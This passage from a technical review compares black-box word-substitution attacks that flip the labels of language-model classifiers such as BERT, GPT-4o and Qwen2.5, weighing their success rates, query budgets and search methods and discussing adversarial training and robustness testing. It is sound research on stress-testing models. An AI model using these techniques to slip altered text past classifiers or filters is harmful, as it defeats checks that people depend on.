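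LBA's correction for asymmetric proposals is also unusual. LBA picks positions and synonyms at random, but calculates the correction from the similarity scores of the old and new texts. The published formula multiplies the acceptance ratio by e^(old similarity − new similarity). When similarity rises from 0.80 to 0.90, this factor is about 0.90, so it slightly penalises the more similar text.

Guo and colleagues say that LBA has the convergence guarantee of Metropolis-Hastings sampling. The standard convergence theorem assumes that each text has a fixed weight. In LBA, the weight depends on which position the search changed last and on counts that keep changing. The theorem therefore does not apply directly, and LBA is better understood as a random search with a learned filter.

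LBA doesn't fully solve the problem of locked positions either. It can change a restored word again, but it only uses positions from its starting set. The fifth step can also undo a useful change. In the five-word example, suppose LBA has C, D and E changed and then changes A again. The label stays wrong, but the change to A isn't needed yet, so a thorough clean-up restores A before the search can add B.

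### How much better LBA does

On Yelp reviews with BERT and 200 queries per text, all the hard-label attacks succeeded on 97.13 percent of inputs because they used the same random start. The share of words they changed was very different:

| Attack | 200 queries | 400 queries | 600 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBA | 8.15% | 7.26% | 6.59% |
| TextHoaxer | 17.22% | 13.68% | 11.33% |
| LeapAttack | 23.03% | 17.03% | 12.55% |
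| HQA-Attack | 23.68% | 16.66% | 12.93% |
| Genetic attack | 34.22% | 25.34% | 20.16% |

LBA did better with 200 queries than any other attack did with 600. It also had the highest similarity at 200 queries, 0.93 compared with 0.86 for TextHoaxer.

However, the table does not show that the other attacks were stuck in local optima. At the smaller budgets, they had mostly run out of queries while still improving. HQA-Attack nearly halved its changes when its budget rose from 200 to 600 queries, whereas a stuck search would have stopped improving. On short film reviews, the gap between LBA and HQA-Attack fell from 11.1 percentage points at 50 queries to 2.4 at 150, where their similarities were almost equal.

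The size of LBA's lead is also uncertain. On long film reviews with BERT and 1,000 queries, Guo and colleagues found that HQA-Attack changed 10.1 percent of the words and LBA 3.7 percent. But Liu, Zhang and colleagues had reported 3.6 percent for HQA-Attack with the same dataset, query budget and kind of classifier. The two groups sampled different numbers of reviews and took their classifiers from different sources, and Guo and colleagues also counted the queries for the random start. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain why one figure for HQA-Attack is nearly three times the other.

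Guo and colleagues tested the two parts of the target function on short film reviews. With only Q, LBA changed 16.6 percent of the words, and 21.8 percent of its accepted proposals fooled the model. Adding A lowered the first figure to 14.0 percent and raised the second to 28.8 percent. Learning from earlier queries therefore helps, as it did in TextHacker. Both versions accept proposals at random, so the test does not show whether LBA would do worse with a fixed acceptance threshold.

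The results against GPT-4o follow the same pattern. With 200 queries per Yelp review, LBA and three other attacks each succeeded 50.7 percent of the time. LBA changed 22.3 percent of the words, and HQA-Attack, the next best, changed 31.4 percent. Many readers would still notice changes to more than a fifth of a long review.

Changing fewer words also made little difference to whether a text kept its original opinion. On short film reviews with 50 queries, LBA changed 14.0 percent of the words in its attacks on BERT, while TextHoaxer changed 21.6 percent. Yet when GPT-4o judged the altered texts, LBA's kept the original label only 0.1 percentage points more often than TextHoaxer's. LBA had a clearer advantage in readability. GPT-4o rated 68.0 percent of LBA's altered long film reviews as fully understandable, compared with 49.8 percent for HQA-Attack.

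Human judges also gave LBA only a small lead on preserving the opinion, with 2.9 points over LeapAttack on short reviews and 2.0 points over TextHoaxer on long ones. With 50 texts per attack and dataset, these differences are weak evidence that LBA is better.

### PivotAttack: starting from the original

PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, avoids the heavily altered start. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the label stable when the rest of the text changes, then replaces the words in that set. For a candidate set S, it estimates

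p_S = the probability that the label stays the same when S is kept and other words are randomly masked.

PivotAttack starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that gives the highest probability p_S, until p_S passes a threshold. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then adds "character". It uses a multi-armed bandit method to allocate queries, taking more samples for sets whose ranking is still uncertain and fewer for those that are clearly better or worse.

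This ranking can find combinations that testing one word at a time misses. In the A-B-C example, suppose each word that is not kept changes with probability one half. If A is kept, B and C both change a quarter of the time, so the label stays the same 75 percent of the time. If either B or C is kept, the label always stays the same. PivotAttack would therefore rank B and C above A, whereas the one-word scores put A first. Replacing B and then C flips the label, so the search doesn't have to escape the local optimum at A.

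PivotAttack uses randomness differently from LBA. It uses random samples to measure the words, then builds its set greedily. Liang and colleagues suggest beam search to find better sets, though this would take more queries. They do not suggest random acceptance.

PivotAttack also limits how many words it may change, which helps explain why its success rates are far below LBA's. Against BERT with 100 queries per text, its success rate on short film reviews was 6.2 percentage points higher than HyGloadAttack's. On Yelp reviews, the two had the same low success rate, but PivotAttack changed 1.0 percent of the words and HyGloadAttack 2.1 percent. On Amazon reviews, HyGloadAttack had the higher success rate, at 16.3 percent compared with 15.5 percent for PivotAttack.

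Choosing words in an order based on how they work together brings a modest gain over choosing them at random within the same budget. When Liang and colleagues replaced the chosen set with a random one, the attack's success rate against a recurrent network fell from 50.6 to 46.0 percent on short film reviews and from 16.8 to 13.7 percent on Yelp reviews.

### OASIS: one search after another

If one search fails on a text, another may still succeed. *OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) therefore chains three attacks. Each attack starts again from the original text and can use what remains of a shared budget of 1,000 queries. The chain stops when it finds a text with a wrong label, at most 10 percent of its words changed and a similarity of at least 0.9.

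Seven attacks can form 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ordered chains of three. OASIS searches these chains with a genetic algorithm, using short film reviews and BERT, looking for a high success rate with few changed words. The search selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard, which takes substitutes from a language model, and then TextHacker. OASIS used this order in all later tests.

The genetic algorithm keeps 30 chains and runs for ten generations, which allows about 300 evaluations after the first population. There are only 210 possible chains, so this part of OASIS did not need a random search. A deterministic program could have evaluated every chain and been certain to find the best one on the sample.

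Against a version of Qwen2.5 trained for the task, the results were:

| Attack | Short reviews (SST-2): success | Yahoo questions: success |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS chain | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| HQA-Attack alone | 37.5% | 55.8% |
| Chain of the three best single attacks | 40.1% | 49.5% |
| Randomly chosen chain | 34.5% | 42.6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gain from combining attacks to the fact that different attacks succeed on different texts. The three best single attacks succeeded on largely the same texts, so combining them added less. When one attack fails on a text and a later one succeeds within the same limits, the classifier's robustness cannot explain the first failure.

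The later successes do not prove that the earlier search was at a local optimum. Some may come from a larger search space, because VIWHard's language model can propose words that are not on HQA-Attack's list. An earlier attack may also have run out of queries.

The chain of the three best attacks begins with HQA-Attack and gives it the full budget, so it should succeed at least about as often as HQA-Attack alone, but on Yahoo questions its success rate was 6.3 points lower. Either the chain ran HQA-Attack differently, or results vary between runs by more than many of the differences in the table.

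The comparisons change both the attacks in the chain and their order, so they do not isolate the effect of order. They do support trying a different search after one fails. A fixed sequence of different attacks can provide the fresh attempts that a random search gets from repeated runs.

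## Success rate against number of queries

A high success rate can come from a good search method, a large search space or many queries. Comparing success rates therefore shows which search method is better only if the attacks use the same search space and query budget.

Published comparisons have often changed the search space along with the search algorithm. Jin and colleagues reported in 2019 that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) attributes the difference to TextFooler's looser constraints. With stricter constraints, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. TextAttack's documentation, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, advises against directly comparing the toolkit's ready-made versions of published attacks because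 their constraints differ.

Query budgets matter because a ranking search stops after the last word on its list, while a particle swarm keeps trying until it succeeds or reaches its iteration limit.

### The 2020 benchmark

The fullest comparison in fixed search spaces is still the one Yoo and colleagues published in 2020. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews and sentence pairs, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the two sets of reviews. They ran the same searches on each of these five combinations of model and dataset, with substitutes from word embeddings, HowNet or WordNet, which made 15 settings. No search could change a word more than once. The tests used 500 film reviews and 1,000 texts from each of the other datasets. Both victim models are now old, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

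Two of the settings against BERT show the range of results:

| Search | Yelp, embeddings: success | Queries | Words changed | Film reviews, HowNet: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% | 48.8% | 49 | 9.9% |
| Ranking by unknown token | 33.2% | 187 | 6.5% | 53.6% | 58 | 7.8% |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 | 4.4% | 73.6% | 205 | 6.2% |
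| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% | 78.6% | 214 | 6.1% |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% | 81.2% | 632 | 6.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% | 80.0% | 1,670 | 6.4% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% | 82.4% | 2,039 | 6.5% |

The query counts are averaged over successful attacks only, so the average of 187 for ranking by unknown token leaves out the two thirds of Yelp reviews on which it failed. The averages also cover different reviews, since the swarm's includes hard reviews on which the ranking failed. The modification rates are easier to compare because they cover only texts that every search attacked successfully.

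### Short reviews

On the short film reviews, the swarm's success rate is 28.8 percentage points higher than that of the unknown-token ranking. Greedy search, which is deterministic, closes 25.0 points of that gap. The swarm uses almost ten times as many queries to gain the remaining 3.8 points.

PWWS alone makes up 20.0 points, more than two thirds of the gap to the swarm, although it has no way of leaving a local optimum. Like the unknown-token ranking, it goes through the words once in a fixed order. The gain comes from a better ranking, because PWWS first tests what each word's substitutes can achieve. But PWWS is hard to recommend for short texts, because it made more queries than greedy search in eight of the 15 settings, and greedy search succeeded 1.5 points more often on average.

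Greedy search fell behind the other methods when the substitutes came from WordNet. Against BERT on the same film reviews, it succeeded 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.8 percent for the beam of eight, 65.6 percent for the genetic algorithm and 65.4 percent for the swarm. Greedy search broke 297 reviews and the beam broke 329, so keeping only the best text at each step missed roughly one vulnerable review in ten. This is the best evidence in the benchmark that greedy search gets stuck. It is also evidence that determinism is not to blame, because the beam search is deterministic too and did as well as either random search, with 303 queries instead of 1,063 or 2,078.

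### Long reviews

The case for the swarm is stronger on Yelp reviews. It beat greedy search by 7.7 points and the beam of eight by 4.5 with embedding substitutes, and by 11.7 and 7.6 points with WordNet. A wider beam would probably have needed many more queries to catch up, since doubling the width from four to eight added only 0.7 points with embeddings and 1.4 with WordNet.

To gain this lead, the swarm made about 108 times as many queries per success with embeddings as the unknown-token ranking did. It also changed twice as many words as the beam did. Its texts had 47 percent higher perplexity than the originals, compared with 20 percent for the beam's, so they probably read less naturally.

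Across all 15 settings, the success rate of particle swarm optimization averaged 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with a width of eight. Yoo and colleagues report that it used 6.3 times as many queries on average, excluding one extreme case, or 10.8 times as many with that case included. Nearly all of its advantage in success rate comes from long texts, averaging 2.8 points over the six Yelp settings and 0.1 points over the other nine.

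The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than beam search in only one of the 15 settings, by 0.4 points, and used more queries in 11. It beat greedy search in all nine settings with short texts. On Yelp reviews, though, greedy search had the higher success rate in five of the six settings and used between an eighth and a third as many queries. The genetic algorithm picks one word at random for each mutation, and many of the words in a long review are unhelpful to change.

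The benchmark does not show why the swarm did so well on long reviews. The swarm draws at random, keeps 60 texts and makes the most queries, and none of the deterministic searches in the benchmark can undo a change. The local search by Liu and colleagues can undo changes, and it nearly matched the swarm on long film reviews.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that the score may be approximately submodular for models like BERT. Greedy search's good results fit that idea, even though Liu and colleagues found almost no inputs for which the score was exactly submodular.

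### What happens when the word order is random

The benchmark tests randomness directly with a version of the ranking search that shuffles the words instead of ranking them, then chooses substitutes greedily as usual. If ranking searches were getting trapped because of their fixed order, shuffling should help.

It made things worse in all 15 settings when compared with ranking by unknown token. The size of the loss depended on the source of substitutes:

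| Substitutes | Average loss from shuffling | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
| WordNet | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| HowNet | 9.4 points | 20.0 points |

HowNet offers many more substitutes, so a search has more ways to waste changes. Wasted changes matter even when the search may continue through the whole text, probably because the constraints limit how far the whole text may differ from the original. A change to an unimportant word can use up part of that limit and so rule out a more useful change later.

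A bad ranking can lead to a lower success rate than a random order. On sentence pairs with HowNet substitutes, attacks on BERT succeeded 68.4 percent of the time with ranking by gradient and 82.6 percent of the time with a random order.

The benchmark does not test shuffling again after a failure, which is a natural use of randomness. On a Yelp review with embedding substitutes, an attacker could probably make more than a hundred passes with the queries that one successful swarm attack uses. Comparing the swarm with repeated passes would be fairer than comparing it with a single pass.

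### The price of one more success

The averages make the trade-off look gentler than it is, because they hide how few extra texts each costlier search breaks. Multiplying success rates by average queries gives the approximate price of each extra success for every 1,000 texts attacked:

| Change of search | Yelp, embeddings: extra successes | Queries per extra success | Film reviews, HowNet: extra successes | Queries per extra success |
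|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-token ranking to greedy | 63 | 4,100 | 250 | 550 |
| Greedy to beam of eight | 32 | 64,000 | 26 | 13,000 |
| Beam of eight to swarm | 45 | 160,000 | 12 | 97,000 |

These figures leave out failed attacks, which usually run for the full length of the search, so the total number of queries is higher. The swarm's 12 extra successes on film reviews correspond to only six of the 500 reviews that Yoo and colleagues attacked, and the difference could easily disappear in another sample.

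Yoo and colleagues also measured success within query limits of up to 20,000 for Yelp reviews and 3,000 for shorter texts. This avoids the problem with the averages, since a success counts only if it comes within the limit. On both kinds of review, ranking searches succeed most often at small limits, and greedy and beam search do better at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and the swarm succeed less often. At the smallest limits, a random order beats ranking by deletion or unknown token, because those rankings use one query per word before they change anything.

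Sentence pairs are an exception, because ranking their words has little benefit. With embedding substitutes, greedy search averaged seven queries and a success rate of 19.8 percent, while the unknown-token ranking averaged 22 queries and 19.3 percent. So few words had a permitted substitute that trying every change took fewer queries than ranking the words.

### When almost any search will do

Nathaniel Berger and colleagues pursued that last point in *Don't Search for a Search Method*. They adapted a method from image attacks that estimates a gradient from the scores of nearby inputs. They expected it to beat the searches in the benchmark, but it hardly did. They then tried heuristics that barely search, such as going through the words in random order and testing one random substitute for each.

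They attacked BERT in the benchmark's search space, in a looser one that lowered two similarity limits from 0.9 to 0.7, and with no constraints. The results for short film reviews, with average queries after each success rate, were:

| Search | Strict constraints | Looser constraints | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest substitute for each word | 11.1% / 5 | 27.0% / 9 | 55.5% / 13 |
| One random substitute for each word | 11.5% / 5 | 33.6% / 9 | 68.3% / 12 |
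| Farthest substitute for each word | 12.3% / 5 | 36.1% / 8 | 78.3% / 11 |
| Random substitutes, repeated passes | 17.3% / 15 | 63.9% / 18 | 98.7% / 16 |
| Ranking by unknown token | 17.8% / 30 | 78.2% / 67 | 99.6% / 154 |
| Greedy | 20.6% / 35 | 84.6% / 209 | 100.0% / 1,112 |
| Beam of eight | 21.8% / 175 | 90.2% / 933 | 100.0% / 2,504 |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% / 2,456 | – | 100.0% / 4,010 |

Under the strict constraints, repeated random passes came within half a point of the ranking search's success rate with half the queries. The random passes could change the same word again, which gave them an advantage.

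The strict search space is tiny. At a similarity limit of 0.9, words in the embedding vocabulary have an average of only 0.72 permitted neighbours, and those with at least one have an average of 2.63. By those averages, a 20-word review has five or six words that can change and roughly 1,200 possible texts, before the other constraints remove some. The swarm averaged more than 2,400 queries per success, so trying every text might well have taken fewer queries.

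This also helps to explain a tie in the benchmark. With embedding substitutes, beam search with a width of eight, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization each broke 109 of the 500 film reviews, or 21.8 percent. That is probably close to the maximum for this search space. Greedy search broke 103 and the unknown-token ranking broke 89. If 109 is the maximum, greedy search missed about one vulnerable review in 18, and a search that never got stuck in a local optimum would have beaten it by only 1.2 percentage points.

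Removing all the constraints also makes the search method unimportant to the success rate, because so many texts then succeed that even greedy search finds one every time. The methods still differ in how much they change the text. Repeated random passes changed 37.5 percent of the words, compared with 9.2 percent for greedy search.

Between these extremes, the choice of search matters a lot. Under the looser constraints, testing one random substitute for each word succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, while beam search with a width of eight succeeded 90.2 percent of the time. The claim in the paper's subtitle that simple heuristics suffice is therefore too strong for that search space. In the text, Berger and colleagues conclude more carefully that the benchmark's constraints are too strict, and its victim models too easy to break, for meaningful research on search methods.

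Their figures for the genetic algorithm differ from the benchmark's. On film reviews with embedding substitutes, they report 2,659 queries per success, while Yoo and colleagues report 516. The two sets of figures are almost the same for greedy search and the swarm, so the genetic algorithm's queries per success is the least certain number in this comparison.

### Newer victim models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared ranking, greedy, beam, genetic and swarm searches on a current language model with the same substitutes and budget. Several recent studies hold some of these conditions fixed.

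*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* comes closest in its choice of substitutes, since every attack takes synonyms from WordNet. The attacks differ only in how they pick the next word to replace, yet their success against T5 on Yelp reviews ranged from 68 to 76 percent. The most successful one took 882 queries, compared with 525 for the one that scores every word. None of these searches keeps several texts or reverses a change, so the study cannot show how often they get stuck at a local optimum against a newer model.

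Liang and colleagues instead fixed the budget at 100 queries for each of eight label-only attacks. Against Gemma 3 on short film reviews, success ranged from 51.2 to 62.2 percent. Training the victim for its task made a much larger difference than changing the attack. On Yahoo questions, the eight attacks succeeded between 82.7 and 93.5 percent of the time against Qwen2.5 without such training, and between 40.8 and 46.2 percent with it. However, the attacks did not all share a search space, since VIWHard takes its substitutes from a language model and PivotAttack takes them from word embeddings. Guo and colleagues also compared label-only attacks at several fixed budgets.

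*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) tested 14 search methods against four open language models, with the same limit on computation for each method. The task was to find a string that steers the model's response, rather than to substitute words in an existing text.

The 2020 ranking of searches may therefore not hold for today's models. How fast the number of queries grows with text length depends on the search procedure and not on the victim model, so that part of the trade-off still applies. But the number of extra texts that a search breaks by using more queries depends on how the victim combines evidence from different words, so researchers would have to measure it again.

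### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered texts to a model's training data with their correct labels. Because the model keeps changing, the trainer should keep making new texts, and searching for them soon takes up most of the computation.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained a model normally for one pass through the data, then for three more passes with adversarial texts added. Before each of these three passes, they attacked the current model until the number of successes equalled 20 percent of the training set. For their 30,000 Yelp reviews, that makes 18,000 adversarial texts in total. At the benchmark's averages for BERT with embedding substitutes, generating them would take about 1 million queries with gradient ranking, 3.4 million with the unknown-token ranking and 365 million with the swarm. These totals exclude queries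 used in failed attempts, of which there would be about two for every success with either ranking.

The trainer can use gradient ranking here because it has access to the model's internals. Gradient ranking is a sensible choice with embedding substitutes, since it did about as well with them as the unknown-token ranking in the benchmark. Yoo and Qi's A2T attack combines it with a lighter model for checking similarity. A2T took 5,988 seconds for 1,000 long film reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Changing only TextFooler's ranking to gradients cut its time to 8,760 seconds, so this change to the search accounts for most of the saving.

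The cheap attack was good enough to make BERT more robust, at least on long reviews:

| Attack used for testing | Long film reviews: normal training | After A2T training | Short film reviews: normal training | After A2T training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% | 12.7% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 66.0% | 91.6% | 90.6% |
| PWWS | 87.5% | 70.9% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Particle swarm | 43.8% | 16.5% | 81.6% | 73.2% |

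Accuracy on unaltered long reviews rose from 94.0 to 94.5 percent. Adding more adversarial texts did not reliably help. Of the shares Yoo and Qi tried, 20 percent gave the most robust model.

*Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) found that sampling random substitutions gave better results, faster, than the common practice of attacking the model once and adding the successful attacks to the training data. This gives trainers even more reason to limit search. Random sampling helps here because it takes little computation, whether or not it escapes local optima. However, the largest gains came from generating new adversarial texts throughout training, and a stronger attack made models more robust than earlier attacks did. That attack uses best-first search, which always continues from the most promising text found so far and can therefore return to one it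 had set aside. A better search can be worthwhile in training if the trainer has enough computation to keep running it.

### Robustness testing

A weak search makes a model look more robust in testing than it is, because every text the search fails to break counts as one the model can handle. On short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, a tester who relied on the unknown-token ranking would conclude that BERT withstood attack on 46.4 percent of the reviews. For the same model, greedy search lowers that figure to 21.4 percent and swarm search lowers it to 17.6 percent.

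Testers can misjudge newer systems in the same way. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on Jev, a model that answers questions with a probability, a choice or a rating instead of text. Most of the attacks use another language model to propose added or rewritten passages. A single proposal flipped 13.1 percent of Jev's correct decisions, while a full search on the same cases flipped 43.2 percent. The full search made more attempts and used Jev's answers to guide later ones, so the gain does not come from the search rule alone. Synonym replacement flipped only 9.1 percent of decisions, even with a search.

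A narrow search space can hide weaknesses too. In Yoo and Qi's table, the trained model looks robust on long reviews when A2T attacks it, yet TextFooler succeeds on 66.0 percent of them. Both attacks rank words and take substitutes from embeddings, so TextFooler's looser constraints probably explain much of the gap. The swarm attack succeeds less often than PWWS on those reviews, although it usually succeeds more often when both use the same substitutes. Comparing ready-made attacks like these cannot show which search is stronger.

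Reusing old adversarial texts is even riskier, because it involves no search. Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 long film reviews that had fooled the normally trained model after TextFooler altered them. The model trained with A2T classified 94.0 percent of these texts correctly, but new TextFooler attacks against it succeeded on about two thirds of reviews.

For short texts, greedy or beam search needs few enough queries that a credible test should use at least one of them. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm search otherwise. A tester can also combine methods by running a search that needs few queries on every text, then a search that needs more queries on the texts the first fails to break. On Yelp reviews with embedding substitutes, the unknown-token ranking would break about a third of the texts before the second search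 began. The second search should work differently from the first, since Chen and colleagues found that attacks with different search paths break different texts.
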